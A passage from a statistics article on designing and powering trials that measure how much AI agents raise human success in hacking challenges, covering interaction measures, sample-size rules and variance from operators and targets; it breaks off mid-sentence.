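# Statistical power to detect human-agent interaction effects in small hacking trials

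## What a human-agent interaction is and how a hacking trial measures it

A hacking trial is an experiment in which people, AI systems, or both together try to break into computer systems that researchers have set up, and the researchers count how often each succeeds. Governments and AI developers run such trials to learn how much AI adds to what an attacker can do. A human-agent interaction, in the statistical sense, exists when a person and an AI system together achieve more or less than expected from their separate results. Researchers can calculate the expected result in several reasonable ways, and the same results can count as a gain under one and a loss under another.

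The operator is the person who attacks. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools. It plans a step, runs a command, reads the output and plans again until it succeeds or its budget runs out. A target is one thing to break into. The simplest targets come from capture-the-flag competitions, where each challenge hides a secret string of text, called the flag, behind a security weakness. A player proves the break-in by submitting the flag. Tang, Janis and colleagues ran a 24-hour competition of this kind with 17 new challenges in fields such as cryptography, forensics and web exploitation (*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, 2026).

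Other targets are much bigger. In a trial for the UK government's AI Security Institute, the research institute RAND gave 157 participants three end-to-end attack chains, each a sequence of steps that make up a whole operation (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). A cyber range is bigger still because it simulates an entire network, but it counts as one target however many machines it contains, and it is expensive to build. Ranges with live defenders cost even more, as Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) point out in RAND's follow-up to that trial, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*.

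### The three conditions

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least three conditions for any experiment on how much AI helps people do harm. In the human-alone condition, operators work without AI but keep their search engines and documentation, since removing these would make the unaided human look weaker than real attackers are. In the agent-alone condition, the AI attempts the same tasks by itself. In the team condition, operators work with the AI through the interface they would have in real use. H, A and T denote the success rates in these three conditions.

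Researchers most often leave out the agent-alone condition, but without it a trial can't show how much the operators contribute when they work with an agent. Suppose operators succeed on 20% of attempts alone and on 70% with an agent. If the agent alone would have succeeded on 40%, the operators contributed something. If it would have succeeded on 70%, they may have done little more than pass on its output.

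RAND's trial split its participants into a group with AI tools and a group without, which gives T and H. In the follow-up, Sperisen and colleagues ran Claude Code, a nearly autonomous coding agent, on the same challenges, and it solved every one in under an hour. That result is not a suitable value for the missing A, because the participants had used 2025 chatbots, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, while the follow-up used the newer Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Any difference between T and A would mix the effect of teamwork with the effect of newer models.

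Other studies lack a full team condition. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compared ten professionals (H) with seven agents (A) on a university network of about 8,000 hosts. Tang and colleagues come closer to a team result. The best agent in their competition solved 12 of the 17 challenges alone. Its developers then retried the five failures with a person guiding the agent, and solved two more.

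One of those two shows what a real interaction can look like. The agent tried to run a program that needed a graphical display, which its environment lacked, and used its whole budget trying to repair the display. The human told it to study the program's code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later prompted it to look more widely through the code, and the agent did the rest. Still, 14 out of 17 is a poor estimate of T, because the developers retried only the failures, and a second unaided run might have solved some of them too.

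*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices without AI, models alone and novices with models on the same benchmarks, with human experts as a fourth group.

### From four cells to three rates

Epidemiologists met this problem long ago, when they asked whether two exposures together do more damage than the two apart. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, start from a two-by-two table. Write p₁₁ for the risk with both exposures, p₁₀ and p₀₁ for the risk with only one of them, and p₀₀ for the risk with neither. The joint effect is p₁₁ − p₀₀, the separate effects are p₁₀ − p₀₀ and p₀₁ − p₀₀, and the interaction on the additive scale is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate ones:

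(p₁₁ − p₀₀) − [(p₁₀ − p₀₀) + (p₀₁ − p₀₀)] = p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀

*Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the same formula for trials of two drugs. Those trials need a fourth group that gets neither drug, because some patients recover without treatment. In a hacking trial, a human and an agent take the place of the two drugs, and the fourth group is a target that nobody attacks. Its success rate is zero by construction, because nobody submits its flag.

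| | No agent | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| **No human** | 0% | A = 40% |
| **Human** | H = 20% | T = 70% |

When p₀₀ = 0, the formula simplifies to the additive interaction, **T − H − A**. For the rates in the table, which are the running example from here on, it is 70 − 20 − 40 = +10 percentage points. Adding the agent to a human raises success by 50 points (from 20% to 70%), while using the agent alone raises it by 40 (from 0% to 40%), so the agent adds 10 points more when a human is present.

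Whether the fourth cell is zero depends on the kind of task. A flag is practically impossible to guess, but many studies of human-AI teams use questions that can be answered correctly by chance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which humans alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. T − H − A gives −59 points. If half of the reviews are fake, random guessing is right 50% of the time, and using 50 instead of zero in the fourth cell raises the result to −9. A hacking trial that scores multiple-choice questions about an attack would need the same correction.

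### Four quantities, four questions

Researchers can calculate at least three other quantities from these success rates. **Uplift**, T − H, is what an operator gains from access to the agent. The **gain over the better alone**, T minus the larger of H and A, is what an attacker who could use either a human or an agent gains by using both. The literature on human-AI teams often calls this synergy. The **skill contrast** is the uplift among novices minus the uplift among skilled operators, so measuring it requires four groups, one for each skill level with the agent and one for each without it.

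| Quantity | Question | H = 20, A = 40, T = 70 | H = 30, A = 50, T = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift, T − H | How much does the agent help an operator? | +50 | +30 |
| Additive interaction, T − H − A | Does the team exceed the sum of its parts? | +10 | −20 |
| Gain over the better one alone, T − max(H, A) | Does the team beat both of its members? | +30 | +10 |
| Skill contrast | Do novices gain more than skilled operators? | needs both skill levels | needs both skill levels |

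In the last column, the team beats the human by 30 points and the agent by 10, but the additive interaction is −20. The team's gain over the better member alone always equals the additive interaction plus the smaller of H and A (here −20 + 30 = +10), so the gain is never smaller than the interaction. A positive additive interaction therefore guarantees that the team beats both members, but the team can also beat both when the interaction is negative.

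An interaction of −20 points also doesn't prove that the human and agent got in each other's way. Suppose they attack each target separately, without communicating, and an attack counts as a success if either breaks the target. If their successes are independent, their combined success rate is H + A − H × A, which is 65% for H = 30% and A = 50%. The additive interaction is then −15 points without any interference, because H + A counts twice the targets that both would have broken. The team's 60% is only 5 points below this 65%. If the same targets are hard for both, their successes overlap more, so the expected rate falls and the 5-point shortfall may vanish.

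T also cannot exceed 100%, so the additive interaction must be negative whenever H and A add up to more than that. On the RAND challenges that Claude Code now solves every time, with a person stepping in only when a process hung, no team could show a meaningful gain over the agent. Researchers who want to find synergy need targets that the agent often fails to hack.

Uplift and the gain over the better of the human and the AI alone can also rank teams differently. In a companion to the hotel-review task, with the same set-up and AI accuracy, people classified images of birds. Humans alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%, so the team beat its better member by 9 points, which was also its uplift. The hotel-review task had a larger uplift of 14 points, but the team scored 4 points below the AI alone. Someone who saw only the uplift figures would wrongly conclude that people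 and AI complement each other better on the hotel reviews.

The skill contrast also subtracts one difference from another, but it measures effect modification rather than interaction. *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction* (Knol and VanderWeele, 2012) reserves "interaction" for the effect of intervening on two things and uses "effect modification" when researchers intervene on one thing and compare its effect across groups. Researchers can randomly assign an agent to an operator, but they can't assign ten years of experience. In RAND's trial, AI access raised completion of the easiest attack chain by 18 points among novices and by 5 among technical participants, a skill contrast of 13 points. Aguirre and colleagues treat this as only limited evidence that novices gain more. Even a precise estimate wouldn't show whether the difference came from skill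 itself or from something else that skilled people have in common.

### Differences or ratios

All of these quantities are differences in percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 framework instead uses ratios, T/H for uplift and T/max(H, A) for synergy, because ratios have no units and can be compared across tasks that are scored differently. These ratios are 3.5 and 1.75 in the running example, and 2.0 and 1.2 in the example with the negative additive interaction. All four are above 1, so someone who saw only the ratios would judge both teams successful.

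The choice of scale can reverse the sign of an interaction. VanderWeele and Knol show this with data on lung cancer, whose risk per thousand people was 1.1 with neither smoking nor asbestos, 9.5 with smoking, 6.7 with asbestos and 45 with both. On the additive scale the interaction is positive, because the two exposures together add about 30 cases per thousand beyond the sum of their separate effects. On the multiplicative scale it is negative, because the joint risk is 41 times the baseline, while the separate risk ratios multiply to more than 52. They also point out that when both exposures have an effect, there must be an interaction on at least one of the two scales. A reader therefore learns very little from being told only that an interaction exists.

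Their ratio measure cannot be used on the human-agent table, because it divides by p₀₀, which is zero there. It can be used on the skill contrast, where all four cells hold real success rates, and there the choice between ratios and differences matters in practice. Suppose an agent raises the success rate of novices from 2% to 5% and that of skilled operators from 4% to 9%. Novices gain more as a ratio (2.5 against 2.25), but giving the agent to a hundred people of each kind would lead to three more successful attacks by novices and five more by skilled operators. VanderWeele and Knol use the same figures for patients cured by a drug, and conclude that differences are the better guide to where an intervention has the largest effect. That argument seems right if the concern is the number of attacks.

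Ratios have two further weaknesses in small trials. First, T/H is infinite when no unaided operator succeeds, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people a wholly new capability. But if unaided operators truly succeed 5% of the time, a trial with 20 independent attempts has a 36% chance of recording no success, so the warning could arise by chance. Second, the ratio cannot reach 5, Vaccaro and colleagues' example of the smallest effect that matters for safety, when H exceeds 20%, because T would have to exceed 100%.

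With this many defensible numbers, researchers who choose one after seeing the data can nearly always find one that makes their results look good. The remedy is preregistration, which means publishing the quantity, the scale and the analysis before collecting any data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) requires this, and notes that leading AI organisations do not agree on what "uplift" means. OpenAI, for instance, has used the word for the improvement of one model over another, with no human in the comparison.

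### How sure a trial can be

The rates so far have been exact, but a real trial only estimates them. Suppose researchers run 50 independent attempts in each condition and get the same results as the running example: 10 successes for humans alone, 20 for the agent alone and 35 for the team. If they repeated the trial with new operators, the team might succeed 31 times, or 38. The **standard error** is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value. It is about 6.5 percentage points for the team's success rate and larger for quantities that combine several rates, because each rate adds its own error.

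| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | Power if the estimate is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift | +50 | 8.6 | +33 to +67 | nearly 100% |
| Gain over the better one alone | +30 | 9.5 | +11 to +49 | 89% |
| Additive interaction | +10 | 11.0 | −12 to +32 | 15% |

A **95% confidence interval** extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals they computed would contain the true value. A result is **statistically significant** at the usual 5% level when the interval excludes zero. If there were no effect, about one in 20 trials would still give a significant result by chance. Here uplift and the gain over the better one alone are significant, but the additive interaction is not, although all three come from the same 150 attempts.

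**Power** is the probability that a trial gives a significant result when an effect of a stated size exists. If the true rates are 20%, 40% and 70%, this trial would almost always detect the uplift but would miss the additive interaction about 85 times in 100. This is partly because the interaction is small, at 10 points, and partly because its estimate includes the errors of three rates, which is why it usually needs a larger sample than uplift does.

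A non-significant result is therefore not evidence that the interaction is zero. The interval from −12 to +32 is consistent with a team that falls well short of the sum or far exceeds it. To claim that there is no important interaction, researchers have to run an equivalence test, which Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. In this test, researchers fix in advance the largest interaction they would consider unimportant, then show that the data rule out anything larger in either direction.

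Researchers disagree about how strict the thresholds should be. Vaccaro and colleagues want 95% power at the 5% significance level, because in safety work a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the significance level for new causal claims at 0.5%, on the grounds that early false positives set bad precedents in a young field. A trial with unlimited operators could meet both standards, but with 50 attempts per condition, the stricter significance level cuts the power to detect the additive interaction from 15% to about 3%.

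## Why an interaction usually needs a larger sample than a main effect

An interaction is estimated with more random error than a simple comparison, and it is usually smaller than the effects it modifies. Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, derives the figure in his title from these two problems. The figure assumes a particular design and a guess about effect sizes. Hacking trials can differ on both, so the derivation is more useful than the figure of 16.

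### Where the factor of 16 comes from

In a trial with N operators, half novices and half skilled, researchers give the agent to a random half of each kind, which makes four groups of N/4. The agent's main effect is its average effect over both kinds of operator, so it equals the success rate of everyone with the agent minus that of everyone without it. The interaction, or skill contrast, is the novices' uplift minus the skilled operators' uplift.

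Write σ for the standard deviation of a single outcome, meaning how far individual results typically lie from their group's average. For an attempt that succeeds with probability p, σ is √(p(1 − p)). That gives 0.5 when p is 50% and still 0.4 when p is 20%, so it does little harm to assume the same σ in all four groups. The average of n independent outcomes has a variance (the square of its standard error) of σ²/n, and when researchers add or subtract independent averages, the variances add up. The rest takes four steps:

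1. The main effect is a difference between two averages of N/2 operators each. Its variance is σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N, so its standard error is **2σ/√N**.
2. The interaction combines four averages of N/4 operators each. Its variance is 4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N, so its standard error is **4σ/√N**, twice as large.
3. Standard errors shrink with the square root of N. It therefore takes 4 times as many operators to estimate the interaction as precisely as the main effect, and this is enough if the two effects are equally large.
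4. If the interaction is only half as large, its standard error must halve once more, which takes another factor of 4. The total is 4 × 4 = 16.

With 200 operators and σ = 0.5, the standard error is about 7 percentage points for the average uplift and 14 for the skill contrast.

Skilled operators are scarce, and unequal groups increase the required sample further. *Empirical prior distributions for treatment-by-subgroup interaction heterogeneity in random-effects meta-analysis* (2026) explains that this is because the overall effect uses the full sample, while each subgroup's effect uses only part of it. If a share s of the operators is skilled, the interaction's standard error is 1/√(s(1 − s)) times that of the main effect. This ratio is 2 when half are skilled and 2.5 when one in five is, which raises the sample-size factors of 4 and 16 to about 6 and 25.

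Gelman's 2023 post *“You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction,” explained* goes through the argument again but reverses a comparison in a few sentences. One sentence says the ratio of effect to standard error is 4 times higher for the interaction, when it is 4 times lower. Another concerns researchers who use "main effect" to mean the effect in a baseline group, such as the novices alone. That estimate uses only half the operators, so its standard error is 2√2σ/√N. The interaction's standard error is √2 times as large, but the post inverts this ratio. Neither mistake affects the result.

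### Why 80% power takes 2.8 standard errors

If researchers repeated a trial many times, their estimates would follow a normal distribution centered on the true effect, with a standard deviation equal to the standard error. An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of the estimates would pass that threshold, so the power would be 50%. For 80% power, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors in total, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean.

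A design's **minimum detectable effect** at 80% power is 2.8 times its standard error. In the trial with 50 attempts per condition, the additive interaction had a standard error of 11.0 points, so the minimum detectable effect was about 31 points. With H at 20% and A at 40%, the largest possible interaction is 40 points.

Gelman uses the same arithmetic to show that a trial with exactly 80% power for its main effect has only about 10% power for an interaction half that size. At 80% power, the main effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. The interaction is half as large and its standard error is twice as large, so it is only 0.7 of its own standard errors from zero. The few interaction estimates that reach significance would greatly exaggerate the true effect.

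Trial planners still underestimate the sample an interaction needs. The protocol *Gonadotropin therapy in idiopathic hypogonadal non-obstructive azoospermia (APHRODITE Groups 3–4)*, for a trial of hormone treatment for male infertility, plans 430 patients per arm to detect a rise in success from 40% to 50%. It also claims sufficient power to detect a 10-point difference in treatment effect between two groups of patients. That difference is as large as the main effect, but even with patient groups of equal size, its standard error is twice as large. The power is therefore about 30%, and reaching 80% would take roughly 1,550 patients per arm before allowing for dropout.

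### When the factor is 4, or 1, or less

In a balanced design, the general form of the rule is

sample for the interaction ÷ sample for the main effect = 4 × (main effect ÷ interaction)²

How much larger the sample must be depends on the ratio in brackets. The average uplift is 20 points in every row of the table, and the rows differ only in how that uplift is distributed between two groups of operators. The first three rows use Gelman's examples.

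| Uplift in one group | Uplift in the other | Main effect | Interaction | Sample needed, relative to the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | the same |
| 50 | −10 | 20 | 60 | less than half |

The last row is a crossover, where the agent helps one group and hinders the other. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026), in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, describe one in a trial of text messages for people trying to stop smoking. In a simplified version with 1,310 smokers, 41% had stopped with neither of two kinds of message, 43% with either kind alone and 31% with both. Adding one kind of message therefore raised the quit rate by 2 points if people weren't getting the other kind and lowered it by 12 points if they were. The average effect is −5 points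 and the interaction is −14, so detecting the interaction takes only about half the sample needed to detect the average effect.

Gelman's assumption that an interaction is half the size of the main effect is a judgment about the usual case. He has in mind a treatment whose effect varies between groups but stays fairly stable, and he accepts that other cases need other numbers. Several of his readers objected that they knew of no reason to expect one half in particular. The objection matters because the required sample depends strongly on the size of the interaction. For a trial with a main effect of 0.3 standard deviations, a table in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* lists the total sample needed to detect an interaction as 664 participants if the interaction is 0.6 standard deviations and 10,624 if it is 0.15.

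Earlier hacking trials offer little help in guessing the size of the interaction. RAND's trial found uplifts of 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants, which would make the skill contrast slightly larger than the average uplift. In a balanced trial, detecting that contrast would take about 3 times the sample needed to detect the average uplift. But those estimates are noisy, and *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (Gelman, Krefman and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a study planned from such figures can miscalculate its sample. In its hypothetical medical pilot, with 100 patients per group, 94% of treated patients survive against 90% of the others, giving an estimated effect of 4 points with a standard error of 4. If the true effect is 1 point, a study planned around the pilot needs 16 times the calculated sample. Detecting an interaction half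 the size of that true effect multiplies the requirement by 16 again, to roughly 250 times the original figure.

### Rules that start from a different effect

In 2014, the psychologist Uri Simonsohn proposed another rule on the research-methods blog Data Colada. It doesn't require guessing typical effect sizes because it covers one common sequence of studies, in which the first finds an effect and the second tests whether some other factor removes or weakens it. For example, a first trial with 50 novices per group might show that an agent helps them, and a second might test whether the benefit disappears among skilled operators.

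If the benefit does disappear, the interaction is exactly as large as the effect in the first trial. Its estimate combines four group averages instead of two, so its variance is twice as large for the same group size, and each group must double in size to keep the same power. The second trial therefore needs four groups of 100, or 400 operators, compared with 100 in the first. Researchers who keep the first trial's group size, as many do, have 51% power instead of 80%. If the benefit falls by 70% instead of disappearing, the interaction is 0.7 times the original effect. Each group must then be 2 ÷ 0.7², or about 4, times as large as in the first trial, for a total of about 800 operators.

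This rule is consistent with the table above, where an effect that vanished in one group needed no extra sample, because the two rules compare the interaction with different effects. If one group gains 40 points and the other gains nothing, Gelman compares the interaction with the average uplift over both groups, which is 20 points, while Simonsohn compares it with the 40 points of the first study. Detecting an average of 20 points already takes 4 times the sample needed to detect 40. Researchers who quote either multiplier should therefore say which effect they are comparing the interaction with.

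The psychologist Douglas Wahlsten's figure of 7 to 9 times also fits the general formula when one group benefits roughly half as much as the other. If the uplifts are 40 and 20, the main effect is 30 and the interaction is 20, so detecting the interaction takes 9 times the sample.

In *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, Sommet and colleagues (2023) sorted interactions into 12 types by shape (the effect reverses, disappears or merely weakens in the second group) and by the size of the effects within each group. A typical study needs 256 participants to detect a reversed effect, 1,024 for one that disappears and 5,575 for one that weakens, all at 80% power, as Schweizer and Köppel (2025) report in *In Search of the Lost Interaction*. These totals depend on what Sommet and colleagues assumed about typical effects in psychology, and may be too high if real interactions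 are larger. They shouldn't be applied to hacking trials, where an agent can raise success by tens of points, but the order of the three shapes by required sample size still holds.

Sommet and colleagues also examined 159 recent psychology studies and found a median power of 18% for interactions of typical size. Replication results are consistent with such low power. Schweizer and Köppel cite an analysis of 131 replication attempts in which 8 of 41 interactions replicated, compared with 48 of 90 other effects. Low power is probably not the only reason, since researchers who find no main effect can also look for a subgroup in which the effect appears.

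### The objection that interactions are just as easy to detect

Some statisticians deny that interactions are inherently harder to detect. The argument goes back to at least 1935, when Jerzy Neyman complained that interactions between two factors were "practically undetectable" in experiments of ordinary size. Frank Yates replied that researchers can assess interactions only by testing all combinations of the factors. He defined the interaction as half the difference between one factor's effects at the two levels of the other. According to Walwyn and colleagues, he used half the difference partly to give the interaction the same precision as the main effects.

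Researchers get a similar result in modern software when they use effect coding, which enters each factor as −1 or +1. Gelman showed what coding does by simulating 1,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 10 and fitting the same model three times.

| Values for each factor | Standard error, main effect | Standard error, interaction |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and +0.5 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.89 | 1.26 |
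| −1 and +1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

In the last row the interaction's disadvantage has apparently vanished. But the coding changes the coefficients too. The main-effect coefficient is now half the average uplift, and the interaction coefficient is a quarter of the skill contrast. An average uplift of 40 points becomes 20, and a skill contrast of 20 points becomes 5. Each standard error shrinks in the same proportion as its coefficient, so the ratio between them, which determines the power, stays where it was. (The middle row has a trap of its own, because the "main effect" there is the effect in the group coded 0.)

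Effect coding therefore gives equal power only if the *coefficients* are equal. *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a tutorial from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, explicitly assumes this. Its simulation sets all three coefficients to 1, with 40 participants in four groups, and gives a power of about 35% for each. In the comments on Gelman's first post, Jake Westfall called the post's title misleading because equal standardised effects give equal power, but he agreed that interactions are usually smaller.

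Jones (2025), in *Do factorial designs really provide equal power for interactions as main effects?*, describes when the main effects and interaction of two treatments have equal coefficients. The average outcome must be the same for people who get neither treatment or only one, and higher for people who get both. His simulation of that case gave 83% power for each main effect and 82% for the interaction. Jones calls the case contrived, since neither treatment does anything alone. The coefficients are also equal in size, but the interaction is negative, when either treatment alone works as well as both together.

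Both cases fall under the third row of the earlier table, where the interaction is twice the main effect. Medical statisticians use the same threshold. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* notes that a trial's planned sample is generally large enough to detect an interaction twice the overall effect, and the protocol of a back-pain trial, *Design considerations in a clinical trial of a cognitive behavioural intervention*, relies on this threshold.

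Walwyn and colleagues reject the common advice that studying interactions takes four times as many patients. They say it applies only to trials planned on the assumption that there are none. They are right that Yates's interaction is as precise as his main effects, but his definition halves both the skill contrast and its standard error. A 20-point contrast becomes a 10-point interaction, and researchers who care about the 20 points still need the same number of operators.

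### Sample sizes for the running example

The additive interaction, T − H − A, is the uplift minus A. It is easier to estimate precisely than the interactions in most medical and psychological trials because A comes from a program that researchers can run repeatedly on the same targets, while T and H depend on operators, who are few and slow. If researchers run the program often enough to estimate A precisely on those targets, A adds almost no error, and the interaction has nearly the same standard error as the uplift. The interaction still needs a much larger sample when it is much smaller than the uplift. In the running example (H = 20%, A = 40%, T = 70%), the interaction is 10 percentage points and the uplift is 50.

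With independent success-or-failure outcomes, the number of attempts needed in each condition is

n = 2.8² × (sum of p(1 − p) over the conditions that contribute error) ÷ (effect)²

The values of p(1 − p) are 0.16 for H, 0.24 for A and 0.21 for T. Detecting the uplift takes 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.50², which rounds up to 12 operators per arm. For the interaction, only the last number changes, from 0.50² to 0.10². Because the effect is a fifth as large, detecting it takes 25 times the sample.

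| Quantity | True size | If A is known | If A comes from only n runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift, T − H | 50 points | 12 operators per arm | the same (A plays no part) |
| Gain over the agent, T − A | 30 points | 19 team operators | 40 per condition |
| Additive interaction, T − H − A | 10 points | 291 operators per arm | 479 per condition |

The figure of 12 is a little too low, because the normal approximation is poor for such small counts and an exact test would need several more. All the figures also leave out variation between targets, which can raise the required sample sizes considerably.

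Here too, it takes many runs before the agent's performance can be treated as known. With 1,000 independent agent runs, the interaction still needs 358 operators per arm, and with 5,000 runs it needs 302. Using more runs to reduce the number of operators is worthwhile if a run costs a few dollars and a skilled operator costs a day's wages, but the runs must use the same model, tools and budget as the team's agent.

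The gain over the agent needs the fewest operators of the three, 19 in total compared with 24 for the uplift, because the team is the only condition that still contributes error. Researchers can also omit the human-alone group if they are confident that the agent alone outperforms the human alone. A trial that only tests whether a person adds anything to an agent can therefore be quite small.

The sample needed to detect the interaction depends heavily on the team's true success rate, T. If T were 80% instead of 70%, the interaction would double to 20 points and the required sample would fall from 291 operators per arm to 63. If the human and agent attacked the same targets separately, with independent successes, T would be 52%. The interaction would then be −8 points, and detecting it would take 502 operators per arm.

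When A is known, the interaction is as easy to detect as the uplift in two cases. If the agent never succeeds alone, the two quantities are identical. If the uplift is half of A, they have the same size but opposite signs. If the uplift is less than half of A, the interaction is easier to detect. Suppose the agent alone succeeds on 60% of attempts, people alone on 20% and teams on 40%, perhaps because operators keep interrupting a plan that would have worked. Detecting the uplift of 20 points takes 79 operators per arm, while detecting the interaction of −40 points takes 20.

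Rerunning the agent does not reduce the error in the skill contrast, because all four of its groups contain people, so Gelman's rule applies almost unchanged. Suppose an agent raises novices from 20% to 70% and skilled operators from 50% to 80%. The average uplift is 40 points, and 10 operators in each of the four groups are enough to detect it. The skill contrast is 20 points, half the average uplift, and detecting it takes 153 operators per group, or 612 in total, half of them skilled. If only one operator in five is skilled, the total rises to about 985, of whom 197 must be skilled. RAND's trial had 157 participants across all skill levels.

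## How operators, targets and repeated agent runs limit precision

Detecting the 10-point interaction in the running example takes 291 operators per arm if each operator makes one attempt and all attempts are independent. Skilled operators and good targets are too scarce for that, so researchers usually ask each operator to attack several targets and give all operators the same ones. The attempts are then no longer independent. An operator who breaks the first target is more likely than average to break the second, so the second attempt adds less information than an attempt by a new operator would. Similarly, if a target depends on an obscure flaw, nearly everyone struggles with it, and twenty failures on that target may all be due to the same flaw.

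The **intraclass correlation**, ρ, measures this dependence. For operators, it is the share of variance in results due to stable differences between people. If each operator makes m attempts, the **design effect** is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the total number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would estimate the average equally well.

Two studies give a rough idea of how strongly the results of one operator's attempts are correlated. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (Kim, Carney and colleagues, 2025) counted the attack techniques that 33 security professionals used against a simulated company network. Differences between people accounted for 25.5% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.255. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.48 for cybersecurity students' grades across course modules.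 If 20 operators attack three targets each, their 60 attempts provide about as much information as 40 independent attempts at a correlation of 0.255, or 31 at 0.48. Neither study measured success against separate targets, so the correlation in a hacking trial could be different.

### Where the error in the uplift comes from

Suppose p operators work alone, another p work with the agent, and all of them attack the same q targets once. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, work out the precision of this design and many others. Their examples come from psychology, where participants judge faces or words, but the algebra carries over. Each attempt scores 1 or 0, and its score is a sum of five parts:

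score = average of the condition + operator's skill + target's difficulty + target-by-condition deviation + residual

An operator's skill and a target's difficulty are each measured as a difference from the average, and each has its own variance. The target-by-condition deviation is the difference between a target's success rate in one condition and the rate predicted from its difficulty and the condition's average. For instance, a flaw buried in 50,000 lines of code may be easy to find with an agent and nearly impossible to find without one. The residual includes both luck and the fit between an operator and a target, since a specialist in web attacks may do well on one target and badly on the next. If each operator attempts a target only once, researchers cannot separate luck from the effect of that fit.

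The variance of the uplift follows in three steps:

1. Averaging over a whole arm shrinks each part differently. The arm has p operators, so skill contributes σ²(operator)/p. It has pq attempts, so the residual contributes σ²(residual)/(pq). The target-by-condition deviations contribute σ²(target by condition)/q, however large p is, because all operators in the arm face the same q deviations.
2. The uplift is the team average minus the human-alone average. Both arms attack the same targets, so the targets' difficulty appears in both averages and cancels.
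3. The arms have different operators, deviations and residuals. These don't cancel, and their variances add up:

**Var(T − H) = 2σ²(operator)/p + 2σ²(target by condition)/q + 2σ²(residual)/(pq)**

Suppose the variances are 0.04 for operators, 0.03 for difficulty, 0.02 for target by condition and 0.10 for the residual. They sum to 0.19, close to the variance of a single attempt in the running example (0.16 for humans alone, 0.21 for teams). Operators account for 21% of the total, a little less than in Kim and colleagues' data. A target-by-condition variance of 0.02 corresponds to a standard deviation of 14 percentage points in each condition and 20 points for the uplift. If the average uplift is 50 points, roughly two-thirds of targets have an uplift between 30 and 70 points.

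| Operators per arm | Targets | Operator term | Target term | Residual term | Standard error of uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 0.0040 | 0.0133 | 0.0033 | 14.4 points |
| 40 | 3 | 0.0020 | 0.0133 | 0.0017 | 13.0 points |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.0001 | 0.0133 | 0.0001 | 11.6 points |
| 20 | 6 | 0.0040 | 0.0067 | 0.0017 | 11.1 points |

Twenty operators per arm on six targets give a more precise estimate than a thousand operators per arm on three targets. A formula for independent attempts would give a standard error of about 8 points for the first row, a little more than half the actual value.

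(Judd and colleagues write the formula with the total number of participants and code the two conditions as +1 and −1. Under that coding, the 0.02 used here becomes 0.01, which matters to anyone who enters it into their online power calculator.)

Researchers can reduce the operator term without recruiting more people by having each operator attack some targets with the agent and others without it. Skill then cancels in the same way as difficulty, leaving the variation in how much the agent helps each person. Judd and colleagues recommend this design where it is feasible, but warn that experience in one condition can carry over into the other. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ten participants alternated between working with and without AI over two months, while another 47 mostly did one task each in one condition. Alternating does not reduce the target term, because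 an agent that happens to suit the chosen targets will suit them for every operator.

### The limit that targets set

As the number of participants, p, grows, the first and third terms of the formula shrink toward zero, but the second does not change. Power therefore levels off below 100%. Judd and colleagues call this surprising because many researchers assume that enough participants will give enough power. They plot an example in which each target appears in only one condition and the effect is half a standard deviation. With 8 targets that account for 30% of the variance, the maximum power under their formula is about 20%. They also cite a meta-analysis of lie-detection studies, which averaged 80 participants but only 12 targets.

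The additive interaction, T − H − A, has a target-by-condition term for each of its three conditions. With three targets and a variance of 0.02 per condition, these terms add 3 × 0.02/3 = 0.02 to the variance of the estimate. The standard error therefore cannot fall below √0.02 = 0.14, or about 14 points, no matter how many operators take part or how often the agent runs. At that floor, power to detect a 10-point interaction is 11%, and the minimum detectable effect is 40 points, the largest interaction possible given H and A in the running example.

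The true limit is probably worse, because differences in difficulty don't cancel in the additive interaction. Suppose a trial happens to use targets that are 10 points easier in every condition, so that H rises from 20% to 30%, A from 40% to 50% and T from 70% to 80%. The uplift is still 50 points. The additive interaction falls from +10 to zero, because it subtracts two success rates and adds only one. With R agent runs on each target, its full variance is

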